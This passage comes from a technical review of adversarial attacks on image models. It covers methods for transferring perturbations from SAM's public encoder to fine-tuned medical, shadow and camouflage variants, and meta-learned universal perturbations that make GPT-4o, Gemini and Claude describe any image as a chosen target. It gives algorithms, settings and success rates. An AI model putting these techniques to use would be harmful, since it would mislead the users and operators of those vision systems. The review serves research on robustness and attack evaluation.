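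That substitution removes fine-tuning from the training. If two perturbations work equally well on the pretrained encoder but only one still works after fine-tuning, the objective gives both the same score. The method therefore assumes that perturbations that work across many images will also work across related models. An attacker could instead fine-tune SAM on several public datasets and reward starts that work on all the resulting models, but Xia and colleagues did not try this.

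The two objectives can also conflict. A universal perturbation may set every pixel to its upper or lower bound, as those of Khrulkov and Oseledets do, whereas an initialisation meant for adaptation may work better with pixel values inside the bounds.

### The Reptile update

To serve both objectives, Xia and colleagues use Reptile, a simple meta-learning algorithm. Starting from the current $\delta$, it optimises each objective separately for several steps, which gives two endpoints $\tilde\delta_1$ and $\tilde\delta_2$, and then moves $\delta$ towards their average:

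$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\eta\cdot\frac{1}{2}\Big[(\tilde\delta_1-\delta)+(\tilde\delta_2-\delta)\Big]$$

For example, a pixel might have a current start of 2. From there, five adaptation steps bring it to 8, and the search for a universal perturbation brings it to 4. These moves are +6 and +2, so their average is +4. With $\eta=1$, the value Xia and colleagues use, the new start is 6. With $\eta=0.5$, it would be 4.

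If a pixel's perturbation starts at 6, the later attack can still move it to either limit. With a budget of 10 and steps of 2, it can reach +10 in two steps or −10 in eight, so ten steps are enough to reverse it.

The endpoints come from different procedures. For adaptation, the algorithm takes five signed gradient steps that increase the feature distance. For universality, it searches for the smallest additional change that pushes the feature distance past $\lambda$, by running an attack within a small limit and gradually widening that limit. This resembles the universal-perturbation algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, except that the goal is to cross a feature-distance threshold rather than change the label. Xia and colleagues say the combined update is meant to follow directions in which the gradients of the two objectives have a large inner product, so that progress on one objective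 also advances the other.

In Xia and colleagues' algorithm, the two perturbations return to their common start only once per pass through the data, not after every image. Each goes through all the images separately, and with $\eta=1$ the new start is the mean of the two results. Training repeats this seven times.

The data consisted of 20,000 natural images, half from ImageNet and half from SA-1B, and the encoder was ViT-H. Seven passes with five adaptation steps per image require 700,000 gradient computations, the same number as 70,000 ordinary ten-step attacks, not counting any work on the universal objective. The attacker does this computation once, in advance, and can reuse the resulting starting point on every later image.

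If the training steps were as large as the attack's, five of them could change a pixel's value by 10 levels. The adaptation endpoint might then depend heavily on the last few images of a pass. Averaging it with the universal endpoint would reduce this effect but not remove it.

### Adjusting the start to one image

Before the main attack on a particular image, Xia and colleagues take one signed gradient step of size 4, intended to bring the image's features closer to the encoder's average features over natural images. They add this step to the learned start, clip the sum to the budget and begin the ten-step attack from there.

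In the worked example, the adjustment turns the pixel's start of 6 into either 10 or 2.

The attack makes this adjustment because SAM was trained on few CT scans, so its gradients on such an image may be a poor guide to what will damage a model trained on CT scans. An image whose features look more natural may yield better gradients. This differs from exploiting a weakness that all variants share. With the adjustment, the full attack starts from two components, a universal one learned from 20,000 images and a small one computed for the image at hand, and the ablation does not separate their effects.

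### Why the pretrained model's gradient deviates

The other half of the method concerns the attack steps themselves. Xia and colleagues divide the encoder into $m$ modules, with the output of each feeding the next. Let $F_i$ be the Jacobian of the $i$-th module and $H_i$ the change that fine-tuning makes to it. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs and the gradient that the pretrained encoder supplies differ by

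$$\nabla L\cdot\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}(F_i+H_i)-\prod_{i=1}^{m}F_i\right)$$

The bracket is the matrix $E$ of the linear theory, written out module by module.

Suppose a model has two modules in sequence, each with a single input and output. If their pretrained slopes are 2 and 3, the pretrained gradient is their product, 6. If fine-tuning changes the slopes to 2.5 and 2, the variant's gradient is 5. The deviation is −1, but an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient would take the same step in both models. If fine-tuning changes the second slope to −1 instead, the variant's gradient is −2.5, and an attack that follows the pretrained encoder's gradient changes the pixel in the wrong direction.

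Xia and colleagues conclude from their proposition that fine-tuning causes a great deviation. The formula doesn't establish this, because it doesn't specify how large any $H_i$ is. It shows how changes in different modules combine, but the size of their total effect has to be measured. The proposition also evaluates both products at the variant's intermediate outputs. A real attacker sees only the pretrained encoder's outputs, which adds a difference that the formula leaves out.

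### The gradient-robust loss

Since the attacker doesn't know the $H_i$, Xia and colleagues replace them with random noise. They multiply each module's gradient by a Gaussian random factor $\varepsilon_i$ and add the result to the gradient itself. After dropping the terms in which several random factors multiply each other, they arrive at the loss

$$L_{GR}=\left\|\,\Delta^m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\,\Delta^i\,\right\|$$

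where $\Delta^i$ is the difference between the perturbed and the clean output of module $i$. An ordinary feature attack maximises $\|\Delta^m\|$, the shift in the final features. The new loss mixes in small, randomly weighted shifts from all the earlier modules. A perturbation that exploits one fragile path through the pretrained encoder should score less reliably under such a loss than one that disturbs the encoder throughout.

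The derivation is loose. A strict expansion would keep every module's gradient in each noise term, but Xia and colleagues keep only the gradients of the modules before the noisy one, so it is safer to regard the loss as a heuristic inspired by the proposition. The loss may also work for a simpler reason. It attacks intermediate layers as well as the final one, and the measurements of Yu, Wang and colleagues suggest that layers near the input change least in fine-tuning. A comparison with a loss that adds up intermediate shifts without noise would have separated the two explanations, but Xia and colleagues didn't make one.

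They did check that the loss has its intended effect on gradients. On CT scans, they ran separate white-box attacks on the original SAM and the medical variant. The perturbations made with the new loss were more alike between the two models than those from an ordinary momentum attack or from the intermediate-level attack of *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*.

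### Victims and main results

The three victims differed in their task, their data and the way they had been fine-tuned:

| Victim | Test images | Encoder | Fine-tuning of the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Abdominal CT scans | ViT-B | LoRA |
| Shadow | ISTD, photographs with shadows | ViT-H | Adapters |
| Camouflage | COD10K, CAMO and CHAMELEON, photographs of camouflaged objects | ViT-H | Adapters |

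Each field uses a different measure of segmentation accuracy. For CT scans, the Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas, scaled so that a perfect match scores 100. For shadows, the balanced error rate averages the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, so a model that guesses at random would score about 50. For camouflaged objects, the mean absolute error is the average difference between the predicted and true maps at each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A successful attack lowers the Dice score and raises the other two.

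All attacks had a budget of 10 and took ten steps of size 2. In the table below, DMI-FGSM and BSR randomly transform the image at each step. PGN, which is not projected gradient descent, searches for flat regions of high loss. ILPD is the intermediate-level attack. The full attack combines the learned start, the one-step adjustment and the gradient-robust loss.

| Attack | Medical, Dice | Shadow, error rate | COD10K, error | CAMO, error | CHAMELEON, error |
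|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.033 |
| Momentum attack | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.214 | 0.286 | 0.250 |
| DMI-FGSM | 34.51 | 4.39 | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.164 |
| PGN | 43.15 | 5.16 | 0.230 | 0.318 | 0.275 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.146 | 0.226 | 0.178 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.245 | 0.316 | 0.287 |
| Full attack | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.248 | 0.308 | 0.293 |

The full attack almost completely destroyed the medical model's output. On shadows, it caused an error rate of 12.46, more than twice what any rival attack achieved, though the shadow model was still far better than guessing. It had almost no advantage on camouflaged objects, where it beat ILPD by 0.003 and 0.006 on two datasets and did worse than both PGN and ILPD on CAMO.

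The plain momentum attack's results matter most for the claim that weaknesses survive fine-tuning. Without any learned start, perturbations computed on the public encoder halved the medical Dice score and raised the error on COD10K more than eightfold. Xia and colleagues also measured how far the attack moved each model's features. On camouflaged objects, it moved the fine-tuned variant's features about as far as the pretrained encoder's. On CT scans and shadows, it moved the pretrained encoder's features a long way and the variant's much less. This fits the idea that weaknesses survive best when the new task resembles the old one. But Xia and colleagues did not compare the attack with random noise of the same size, or with perturbations from an encoder unrelated to the victim, so it remains unclear how much of the damage comes from inherited weaknesses.

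Xia and colleagues present their method as an addition that strengthens other attacks, and the combinations mostly do outperform those attacks alone. They outperform the full attack alone less consistently. Adding PGN to it raised the shadow error rate from 12.46 to 33.98 but weakened the medical attack, leaving a Dice score of 9.62. Adding BSR slightly strengthened the medical attack, lowering the Dice score to 3.61, but weakened the shadow attack, cutting the error rate to 7.00.

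### What the learned start contributes

The ablation switches the learned start and the gradient-robust loss on and off separately. The camouflage figures are for COD10K, where a second measure, the structure score, compares the shape of the prediction with the ground truth. The score is 0.883 on clean images and falls when an attack succeeds. The rows with both parts switched on come from the main experiment.

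| Attack | Medical, Dice | Shadow, error rate | Camouflage, structure | Camouflage, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, plain | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.3717 | 0.2141 |
| Momentum, learned start | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.3611 | 0.2474 |
| Momentum, robust loss | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.3690 | 0.2178 |
| Momentum, both | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 | 0.248 |
| PGN, plain | 43.15 | 5.16 | 0.3684 | 0.2304 |
| PGN, learned start | 41.13 | 6.46 | 0.3523 | 0.2768 |
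| PGN, robust loss | 15.51 | 10.36 | 0.3625 | 0.2410 |
| PGN, both | 9.62 | 33.98 | 0.358 | 0.262 |

On medical scans, nearly all of the full attack's advantage over the plain momentum attack comes from the loss, so the result provides little evidence about learned starts. The full attack lowers the Dice score by 35.61 points more than the plain momentum attack, and the loss by itself accounts for 34.49 of those points. The learned start lowers the score by 3.29 points by itself, but by only 1.12 when added to the loss.

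On camouflaged objects, the roles of the start and the loss are reversed. The start alone raises the mean absolute error almost as much as the full attack does, while the loss has hardly any effect. With PGN, the start alone raises the error even more than the start and the loss together.

The shadow results are harder to explain. The universal start adds 0.41 points to the plain attack, but 4.39 points when the loss is also used. With PGN, it adds 1.30 points to the plain attack and 23.62 to the version with the loss. The combination has a large effect that neither part produces alone. The one-step adjustment towards natural-image features may explain some of this. The full attack includes it, but Xia and colleagues don't specify whether the ablation rows with only the universal start do. If they don't, some of the jump in the rows with both parts comes from the adjustment, not the universal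 start.

Chance may also explain some of the smaller differences. Xia and colleagues repeated the main attacks with five random seeds on a subset of the test images. For the plain momentum attack, the standard deviation was 1.11 points of Dice, 0.26 points of shadow error rate and 0.004 on the camouflage error. By this measure, the gain of 0.41 from meta-initialisation on shadows is within ordinary variation, while the gain of 0.033 on camouflaged objects is about eight times the standard deviation and the medical gain is three times. These comparisons are rough, because results on the full test sets should vary less than those on a subset.

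### Does the start help most on similar victims?

Xia and colleagues explain the pattern by how much the victim model has inherited from the pretrained encoder. The learned start represents that encoder's weaknesses, so it should be most reliable on a victim that remains close to the encoder, such as the camouflage model, which works on natural photographs. If this is right, it supports both the survival claim and the advantage claim.

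The measures have different scales, so the fairest comparison is proportional. The table below shows how much the start increases the damage in each of the four settings, where damage is the distance from the victim's clean score.

| Added to | Medical, Dice | Shadow, error rate | Camouflage, error | Camouflage, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 8% | 14% | 18% | 2% |
| Momentum with robust loss | 1% | 66% | 16% | 2% |
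| PGN | 5% | 35% | 23% | 3% |
| PGN with robust loss | 9% | 265% | 10% | 1% |

The explanation fits only the top row, and only if one measures camouflage by mean absolute error. In the other three rows, the start helps most on shadows, a task that Xia and colleagues themselves describe as very different from SAM's. A weaker claim holds, that the start contributes more than the loss on camouflaged objects, mainly because the loss contributes so little there.

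The medical victim is also a poor test of the explanation. Its encoder descends from ViT-B, but the start was learned on ViT-H, whose weights the victim never inherited. Unlike the others, it also uses LoRA instead of adapters and CT scans instead of photographs. Any of these differences could account for the start's small effect, and so could the Dice score, which the loss has already driven close to zero. The shadow and camouflage victims are a cleaner comparison because both use adapters on ViT-H, and the explanation does worst on that pair.

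### What the baseline leaves open

The ablation changes almost only the start, but Xia and colleagues don't report what start the plain momentum attack used. With a feature-distance loss, starting at zero would have been a serious handicap. The variation between seeds suggests a random start, since a momentum attack is otherwise deterministic, though the seed may also have determined which images they tested. The same problem arises in training the learned start, where the algorithm begins at zero, so the working version presumably adds some noise.

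Xia and colleagues left out other controls needed to support the claimed advantage: noise with the same per-pixel sizes as the learned start, random restarts, and attacks shorter or longer than ten steps. They also did not compare their start with an ordinary universal perturbation computed on the same 20,000 images with the same amount of compute, which would show whether the meta-learning adds anything.

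The full attack was fast, taking 0.36 seconds per adversarial image, compared with 0.32 for the plain attack, 2.91 for BSR and 3.96 for PGN. These times exclude learning the start. In the time PGN takes, an attacker could run the plain attack from 12 random starts and keep the perturbation that moves the pretrained encoder's features furthest.

Three victim models are also a small sample for a claim about every model fine-tuned from SAM. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other foundation model.

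### Transfer between encoder sizes

In an appendix, Xia and colleagues computed attacks on each of SAM's three encoders and tested them on the other two, using 500 images from SA-1B. The results bear on whether attacks transfer only to models that inherit weights from the attacked model. The three models have the same training data and a similar design, but their encoders differ in size and so can't share a set of weights. The figures below are the mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

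| Surrogate | Victim | Momentum attack | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ViT-L | 24.12 | 9.27 |
| ViT-B | ViT-H | 34.96 | 15.41 |
| ViT-L | ViT-B | 21.11 | 23.05 |
| ViT-L | ViT-H | 25.10 | 28.67 |
| ViT-H | ViT-B | 29.35 | 25.26 |
| ViT-H | ViT-L | 24.71 | 18.12 |

The full attack was stronger in four of the six pairs and weaker in both pairs that used ViT-L as the surrogate. If the learned start captured weaknesses specific to ViT-H, it should have helped whenever ViT-H was the victim. But against ViT-H, the full attack was much stronger with ViT-B as the surrogate and weaker with ViT-L. The start and the loss changed together, so the table doesn't show which was responsible.

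Even the plain attack reduced overlap to between 21% and 35% in models that had inherited nothing from the surrogate. An attacker who knows only that the victim is some kind of SAM may do considerable damage without the right pretrained weights. The natural control for the fine-tuned victims is therefore an attack from a different SAM encoder.

### An attack that searches a region instead of a point

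Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, reused the experimental protocol of the 2024 study and developed another attack on SAM's variants. They assume that each model has whole regions of harmful perturbations, and that an attack transfers when the regions of two models overlap. They therefore look for a region in which every perturbation works on the pretrained encoder, and draw the final perturbation from it at random.

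The region consists of simplexes. A simplex is the set of all weighted averages of a few points, called its vertices, so three vertices give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. The attack, named the Vertex-Refining Simplicial Complex Attack, builds four simplexes with four vertices each, and each vertex is a perturbed version of the image.

Everything depends on the initial vertex, which a ten-step momentum attack finds by maximising

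$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_1-\|g(x+\delta)-\bar g\|_1$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average of the features over 40 random images from SA-1B. The first term pushes the features away from those of the clean image, and the second pushes them towards the typical features of SAM's training data.

Suppose a single feature has a clean value of 0 and an average of 5 over the 40 images. The objective is −5 at the clean value, 1 when the perturbation has moved the feature to 3, and 5 when the feature reaches the average. It stays at 5 if the feature moves further, say to 8, and at −5 if the feature moves below 0. Because the objective can never exceed the distance between the clean and average features, maximising it amounts to a targeted attack. The attack moves the image's features towards those of an average SA-1B photograph, whereas a plain feature attack can move them in any direction.

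The target also removes the difficulty with zero starts. In Qin and colleagues' supplementary algorithm, the search for the initial vertex begins at the clean image, where the second term has a useful gradient but the first does not.

The initial vertex is learned only in a loose sense, because the attacker computes it separately for each image and prepares only the average over 40 photographs in advance. This computation resembles the one-step adjustment in the 2024 attack, but takes ten steps.

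The attack makes three altered copies of the initial vertex by cutting the image into patches and rotating and rearranging them, which gives each simplex its own first vertex. It then adds the remaining vertices one at a time, starting each at the centre of the existing ones and updating it with ten gradient steps. These steps maximise the average feature distance over random points of the simplex. From the third vertex on, the objective also rewards a larger volume, which keeps the vertices from collapsing onto one another.

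This takes far more computation than an ordinary attack. Refining twelve vertices for ten steps each takes 120 steps, and at the best setting each step averages over six random points, so the attack computes about 720 gradients per image, compared with ten for the momentum attack. Qin and colleagues report average times of 1.07 seconds for their method and 0.37 for the momentum attack, but these are per image and iteration, and they propose running the four simplexes on separate processors.

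### Results against the 2024 attack

Qin and colleagues kept the shadow and camouflage victims and added two more. SAM-Road extracts road networks from satellite images, and Grounded SAM segments objects of types it was not trained on. The study covers original, adapter-tuned and fully fine-tuned encoders, so by elimination SAM-Road's encoder is fully fine-tuned and Grounded SAM's is the original. SAM-Road is measured by recall, the percentage of true roads found, and Grounded SAM by mean average precision, also a percentage. A successful attack lowers both. MANDA, in the table below, is an earlier attack that models a region of perturbations as a bell-shaped distribution.

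| Attack | Shadow, error rate | CAMO, error | CHAMELEON, error | SAM-Road, recall | Grounded SAM, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.011 | 0.070 | 0.033 | 67.9 | 51.3 |
| Momentum attack | 3.008 | 0.249 | 0.223 | 34.1 | 42.1 |
| MANDA | 4.257 | 0.297 | 0.294 | 29.5 | 32.3 |
| Full attack of 2024 | 11.960 | 0.307 | 0.326 | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| Simplicial attack | 13.228 | 0.320 | 0.330 | 20.0 | 28.9 |

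These figures come from a separate group that replicated the 2024 attack and found nearly the same shadow error rate, 11.96 against the original 12.46, with a similarly large lead over the momentum attack. The combined method clearly works on that victim. The SAM-Road column extends the evidence to full fine-tuning, where even the plain momentum attack halved the recall. Grounded SAM is weaker evidence that the weaknesses survive fine-tuning, because its encoder was unchanged.

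The simplicial attack beat the 2024 attack on every dataset, mostly by a little. The advertised 12.7% improvement is the largest gain in the comparison and comes from SAM-Road, where recall was 22.96 under the 2024 attack and 20.05 under the simplicial one. Measured from the clean recall of 67.9, the simplicial attack reduced recall by about 6% more than the 2024 attack did. Qin and colleagues also chose settings such as the number of simplexes and the weight on volume by watching the shadow victim's error rate on ISTD, the same dataset they report results on. An attacker with no access to the victim couldn't do that, so the shadow result probably somewhat overstates how well the attack would work in practice.

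### A direct comparison of initial vertices

In one part of their ablation, Qin and colleagues replace their own initial vertex with the learned starting point from 2024 and keep the rest of the simplicial attack unchanged. All the figures are error rates on shadows.

| Initial vertex | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Momentum attack with BSR transformations | 6.012 |
| Momentum attack with their patch rearrangement | 6.258 |
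| Learned start of 2024 | 10.763 |
| Pulled towards SA-1B features | 11.517 |
| Pulled towards SA-1B features, with patch rearrangement | 13.228 |

The learned start raised the error rate from about 6 to 10.8, a much larger effect than the rise from 4.31 to 4.72 that Xia and colleagues found when they added it to the momentum attack. This may be partly because the two attacks use it differently. Later steps in an ordinary attack can overwrite the start, whereas the first vertex of a simplex stays fixed and has an average weight of one quarter in a random weighted average of four vertices. The learned start therefore remains part of the final perturbation, and the comparison measures its value as a universal perturbation as well as a starting point.

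A vertex computed using 40 photographs did slightly better than a starting point learned from 20,000. Qin and colleagues varied the number of photographs between 20 and 200, with five repetitions each, and found that results stabilised above 40. They argue that SAM's gradients are unreliable on images unlike its training data, and that moving such an image towards familiar features corrects them. If they are right, a good starting point for shadows or CT scans only has to bring the image into a range where the pretrained encoder's gradients are informative, and need not contain any weakness common to all images. This may also make the one-step adjustment a plausible source of the large shadow gains in the 2024 study.

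However, the difference between 10.763 and 11.517 is small and was measured on only one victim model and one dataset. The ablation also doesn't test random noise as the initial vertex. Every alternative to the learned start had already been optimised against SAM's encoder on the image in question, so the table compares informed starts only with each other and doesn't measure their advantage over an uninformed one.

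## Experiments that compare learned starts with random starts

Several studies since 2017 have compared attacks that begin from an informed start with attacks that begin from noise or the unperturbed image. None was designed to attack models fine-tuned from the surrogate, so they test whether an informed start helps but not whether the surrogate's weaknesses survive fine-tuning.

### Borrowed and computed starts

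In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) built universal perturbations without images. They fed the perturbation itself into a network and raised the average activation of all its convolutional layers at once, changing no pixel value by more than 10. They normally started from uniform noise, but in one experiment they started from the finished perturbation for VGG-F, a shallow network, and optimised it for three deeper networks.

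Without further optimisation, the borrowed perturbation already changed 39.2% of VGG-19's labels, compared with 43.6% for a perturbation optimised on VGG-19 from noise. The corresponding figures were 39.3% and 47.1% for VGG-16, and 38.6% and 56.4% for GoogLeNet. Optimising from the borrowed perturbation gave better results than optimising from noise, though Mopuri and Garg call the improvement slight. They ran each optimisation until the loss levelled off or the perturbation did best on a small held-out set, so any real gain came from a better final perturbation, not just from faster optimisation.

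The output-diversified starts of Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) require no learning in advance. The attacker draws a random weight for each of the model's outputs, takes a few gradient steps that increase the weighted sum, and begins the real attack from there. Each draw pushes the outputs in a different direction, whereas uniform pixel noise often hardly moves them. Because such a start carries information about the model and the image but takes only those few steps to compute, it is an alternative to any learned start.

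Learned starts are also used in defence. In fast adversarial training, a defender trains a model on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step, so the start strongly affects each example. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual random start with the output of a generator network. Their method needs gradients from the victim model, as Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Random Starts*. A transfer attacker does not have those gradients.

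### A start trained for one gradient step

*Meta Adversarial Perturbations* describes a start $v$ trained for the shortest possible attack. Each training round uses two batches of images. On batch $B$, the algorithm takes the step that an attacker would take. It then measures the loss of the result on a fresh batch $B'$, and changes $v$ to increase that loss:

$$v' = v+\alpha\nabla_v L(B+v),\qquad v\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\left\{v+\beta\nabla_v L(B'+v')\right\}$$

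Because $v'$ itself depends on a gradient, the second update requires the gradient of a gradient, an expense that Reptile avoids.

The experiments used 100 training images from CIFAR-10, a perturbation budget of 8, a step size of 8 and seven ordinary networks. The attacker had access to the victim's gradients. The table gives accuracy on the 10,000 test images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The last column gives the mean accuracy over starts learned on the other six networks, each followed by one step on the victim.

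| Victim | One step from the clean image | Universal perturbation, no step | One step from its own learned start | One step from the other networks' starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 29.3% | 88.9% | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| VGG19 | 49.4% | 83.3% | 36.1% | 34.9% |
| ResNet18 | 41.4% | 45.8% | 20.3% | 23.3% |
| ResNet50 | 35.7% | 33.5% | 17.4% | 17.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 35.5% | 25.5% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
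| SENet | 38.2% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 18.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 32.8% | 45.8% | 16.3% | 18.1% |

The learned start lowered accuracy by 7 to 21 points. A larger perturbation can't explain the drop, because one full step from the clean image already puts nearly every pixel at the edge of the budget. From a learned start, a pixel at +8 whose gradient points downwards ends at 0, so the final perturbation is no larger and may be smaller.

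The baseline is also weak because it starts at the clean image, with zero perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened their single-step attack by adding a random first step, so some of the gain here may come from moving away from the clean image, whatever the direction. The experiment provides little evidence about longer attacks, which usually succeed against undefended networks from any start.

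A start learned on one network worked almost as well on the others. Average accuracy was 37.5% when attacks began from the clean image, 21.5% when they used a start learned on the same network, and 22.5% when they used a start learned on a different one. A start learned without access to the victim's weights therefore gave about 94% of the benefit. The networks had the same training data but separate weights and different architectures. If a start learned on a pretrained encoder helps against its fine-tuned variants, the benefit may likewise not depend on weaknesses inherited from the encoder.

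The universal perturbation in the table was applied as is, with no further gradient steps. On DenseNet121, it did better than one step from the clean image. Taking the same single step from this perturbation would have tested whether training for adaptation adds anything to an ordinary universal perturbation.

### Learned starts and learned optimisers

An attacker can also learn the update rule in advance. *Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhao, Ram and colleagues, 2020) compared learned update rules with learned starts on a difficult problem, computing a universal perturbation from only four images. Each task had two classes with two images each, and the perturbation had to work on four unseen images from the same classes. The attacker could only query the victim, a small network for MNIST or CIFAR-10, and estimated gradients from its outputs.

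Zhao and colleagues trained each method on 1,000 tasks per dataset and tested it on 100 others. One method learned a starting perturbation and then updated it with ordinary gradient steps. Another started from random values but replaced the gradient rule with a small recurrent network, which takes a pixel's gradient as input and outputs the next change to that pixel. A variant of this learned optimiser, which they call a learned fine-tuner, was trained on how well the perturbation worked on unseen images. The table gives the results of training on tasks from both datasets, with a separate learned start for each dataset.

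| Method | MNIST, success after 100 steps | MNIST, steps to 100% | CIFAR-10, success after 100 steps | CIFAR-10, steps to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned start, ordinary updates | 75% | 137 | 96% | 88 |
| Random start, learned optimiser | 77% | 125 | 95% | 72 |
| Random start, learned fine-tuner | 100% | 92 | 100% | 55 |

Projected gradient descent without any learning reached only 50% on MNIST after 200 steps. In an earlier trial on CIFAR-10, it fooled the victim on all four images it used but on fewer than 30% of unseen ones. More steps wouldn't help, because the attack had already succeeded on every image it used. The learned start helped by supplying information from other images.

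A good start mainly saves steps when the attacker optimises one image against a known model. If the attacker instead has a few images and wants a perturbation that works on many, the start can also steer the attack away from solutions that work only on those few. But a universal perturbation trained on all the images from the 1,000 tasks would carry much of the same information as the learned start, and Zhao and colleagues did not try starting from one. They tested the singular-vector method of Khrulkov and Oseledets as a finished attack rather than as a start, and it reached 63% on MNIST.

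The learned fine-tuner needed 33% fewer steps than the learned start on MNIST and 37% fewer on CIFAR-10, even though it began from random values. It also works on images of any size because it treats each pixel separately, whereas a learned start fits only one image size. Learning the fine-tuner was therefore more useful than learning the start, at least on these small networks.

### Targets as tasks

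Xia and colleagues learned their start by combining two objectives with Reptile. In *Make Anything Match Your Target*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite that work as a motivation and use Reptile to attack multimodal models, which take images and text and reply in text. For each target image, they want one perturbation that makes the model describe any picture as if it showed the target. If the target is a photograph of a cat, the perturbation should make the model describe both a street scene and a plate of food as a cat.

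The attacked models are commercial and their weights are private, so the attacker develops the attack on a set of public image encoders and relies on it transferring to the commercial models. The attacker has 20 source images for each target image. The loss decreases as the features of the perturbed source images become more similar to those of several crops of the target.

Each target counts as one task. In every training round, the algorithm draws $B=16$ targets and runs the ordinary attack on each for five passes from the current start $\delta_0$. The Reptile update then averages 16 end points instead of two:

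$$\delta_0\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\left\{\delta_0+\eta\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\delta_{\tau_b}-\delta_0\right)\right\}$$

Here $\delta_{\tau_b}$ is the perturbation adapted to target $\tau_b$. Suppose a pixel starts at 0, and the attacks on four targets take it to +9, +7, +8 and +8. The average is +8, so the start moves toward it. If the attacks take it to +9, −7, +8 and −10, the average is 0 and the pixel doesn't change. The start therefore keeps the changes that many targets share, while changes that differ between targets tend to cancel out.

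How far the start moves depends on $\eta$, which Lu and colleagues set to 1/255. Their algorithm also uses $\eta$ for the step size inside the attack, so this value may not apply to the update above. If it does, 125 rounds move the start only about 39% of the way to a constant average, or at most 6 levels within the budget of 16.

The ablation replaces the learned start with zero and changes nothing else. A zero start causes no difficulty here because the loss has a target. The figures are success rates on source images that the attack never used. An attack counts as successful if a language model gives the descriptions of the perturbed image and the target a similarity score above 0.3.

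| Passes | GPT-4o, zero start | GPT-4o, learned | Gemini 2.0, zero start | Gemini 2.0, learned | Claude Sonnet 4.5, zero start | Claude Sonnet 4.5, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.0% | 54.7% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| 100 | 42.3% | 56.3% | 39.0% | 53.3% | 9.3% | 12.5% |
| 200 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 44.0% | 56.7% | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| 300 | 52.0% | 61.7% | 49.0% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

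After 50 passes, the learned start already matched or beat 300 passes from zero on all three models. The gap between the two starts then narrowed, from 29.7 points to 9.7 on GPT-4o. It narrowed more on the 20 images used in the optimisation, from 32 points to 5. One would expect this pattern if the learned start both saves time and helps the perturbation generalise.

The remaining gap must arise because the start leads the attack to a different solution, not because the attack lacks time to change the pixels. As the algorithm is written, each pass makes one update for every combination of 20 images and five crops. That is 100 updates of one level each, so even 50 passes could overwrite any start many times over.

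A few percentage points of the gap may be due to chance. The full test set has 3,000 image pairs, but almost all the rates for unseen images are multiples of a third of a percentage point, as they would be if only 300 pairs were used. With 300 pairs, the standard error of a single rate near 50% is about 3 points.

The algorithm draws its training targets from the same pool that it later attacks, so the ablation doesn't isolate performance on new targets. It makes 2,000 draws over 125 rounds of 16 targets. With 100 targets in the pool, each target is drawn about 20 times, with five passes per draw. The learned start therefore gets about 100 training passes on each target that the zero start doesn't get.

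A fairer comparison therefore gives the learned start 200 passes and the start from zero 300, to account for the computation used in learning. The learned start still leads by 7.7 points on both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and by 1.7 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it keeps most of its advantage on two of the three models.

Lu and colleagues' main result is a 23.7-point improvement on GPT-4o over the best earlier universal attack, from 38.0% to 61.7%. Changes to the loss and the crops account for 14.0 of those points, and the learned start accounts for the other 9.7.

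### SPARK, a generator of starts

Each meta-learning experiment described so far in this section uses a single starting perturbation for every image. Shahgir and colleagues instead trained a network, SPARK, that produces a new start for each pair of source and target images. They attack vision-language models, and an attack again succeeds if the model describes the source image as though it were the target. The budget is 16.

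SPARK is a convolutional network with 9.8 million parameters and a Transformer block in the middle, which lets distant parts of the image exchange information. It receives the source image, the target's features from three public encoders and the current perturbation, and it outputs a correction. Applying the same network four times gives the start. Each application updates an unbounded number $h$ for every pixel and then squeezes it into the budget:

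$$h^{(k+1)}=h^{(k)}+G_\theta\left(x_s,z_t,\tanh h^{(k)},k\right),\qquad \delta^{(k+1)}=\epsilon\tanh h^{(k+1)}$$

Here $x_s$ is the source image, $z_t$ is the target's features and $G_\theta$ is the network. A pixel with $h=0.5$ has a perturbation of 7.4 levels. If the network adds 1, $h$ becomes 1.5 and the perturbation becomes 14.5 levels. The perturbation stays within 16 levels however much the network adds. SPARK draws the first value of $h$ from uniform noise, so it has a random start itself.

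The training loss comes from PRAFAttack, one of the attacks that SPARK later serves:

$$L=-S_{\text{global}}+0.5\,L_{\text{CLS}}+1.5\,L_{\text{patch}}$$

$S_{\text{global}}$ is the similarity between the final features of the perturbed image and the target. $L_{\text{CLS}}$ and $L_{\text{patch}}$ measure how much the two images differ in selected intermediate layers. $L_{\text{CLS}}$ compares summaries of the whole images, while $L_{\text{patch}}$ compares individual patches and counts only the 60% that match best. Training averages the loss over all four applications, so it optimizes the perturbations as attacks by themselves and doesn't measure how well they work as starting points.

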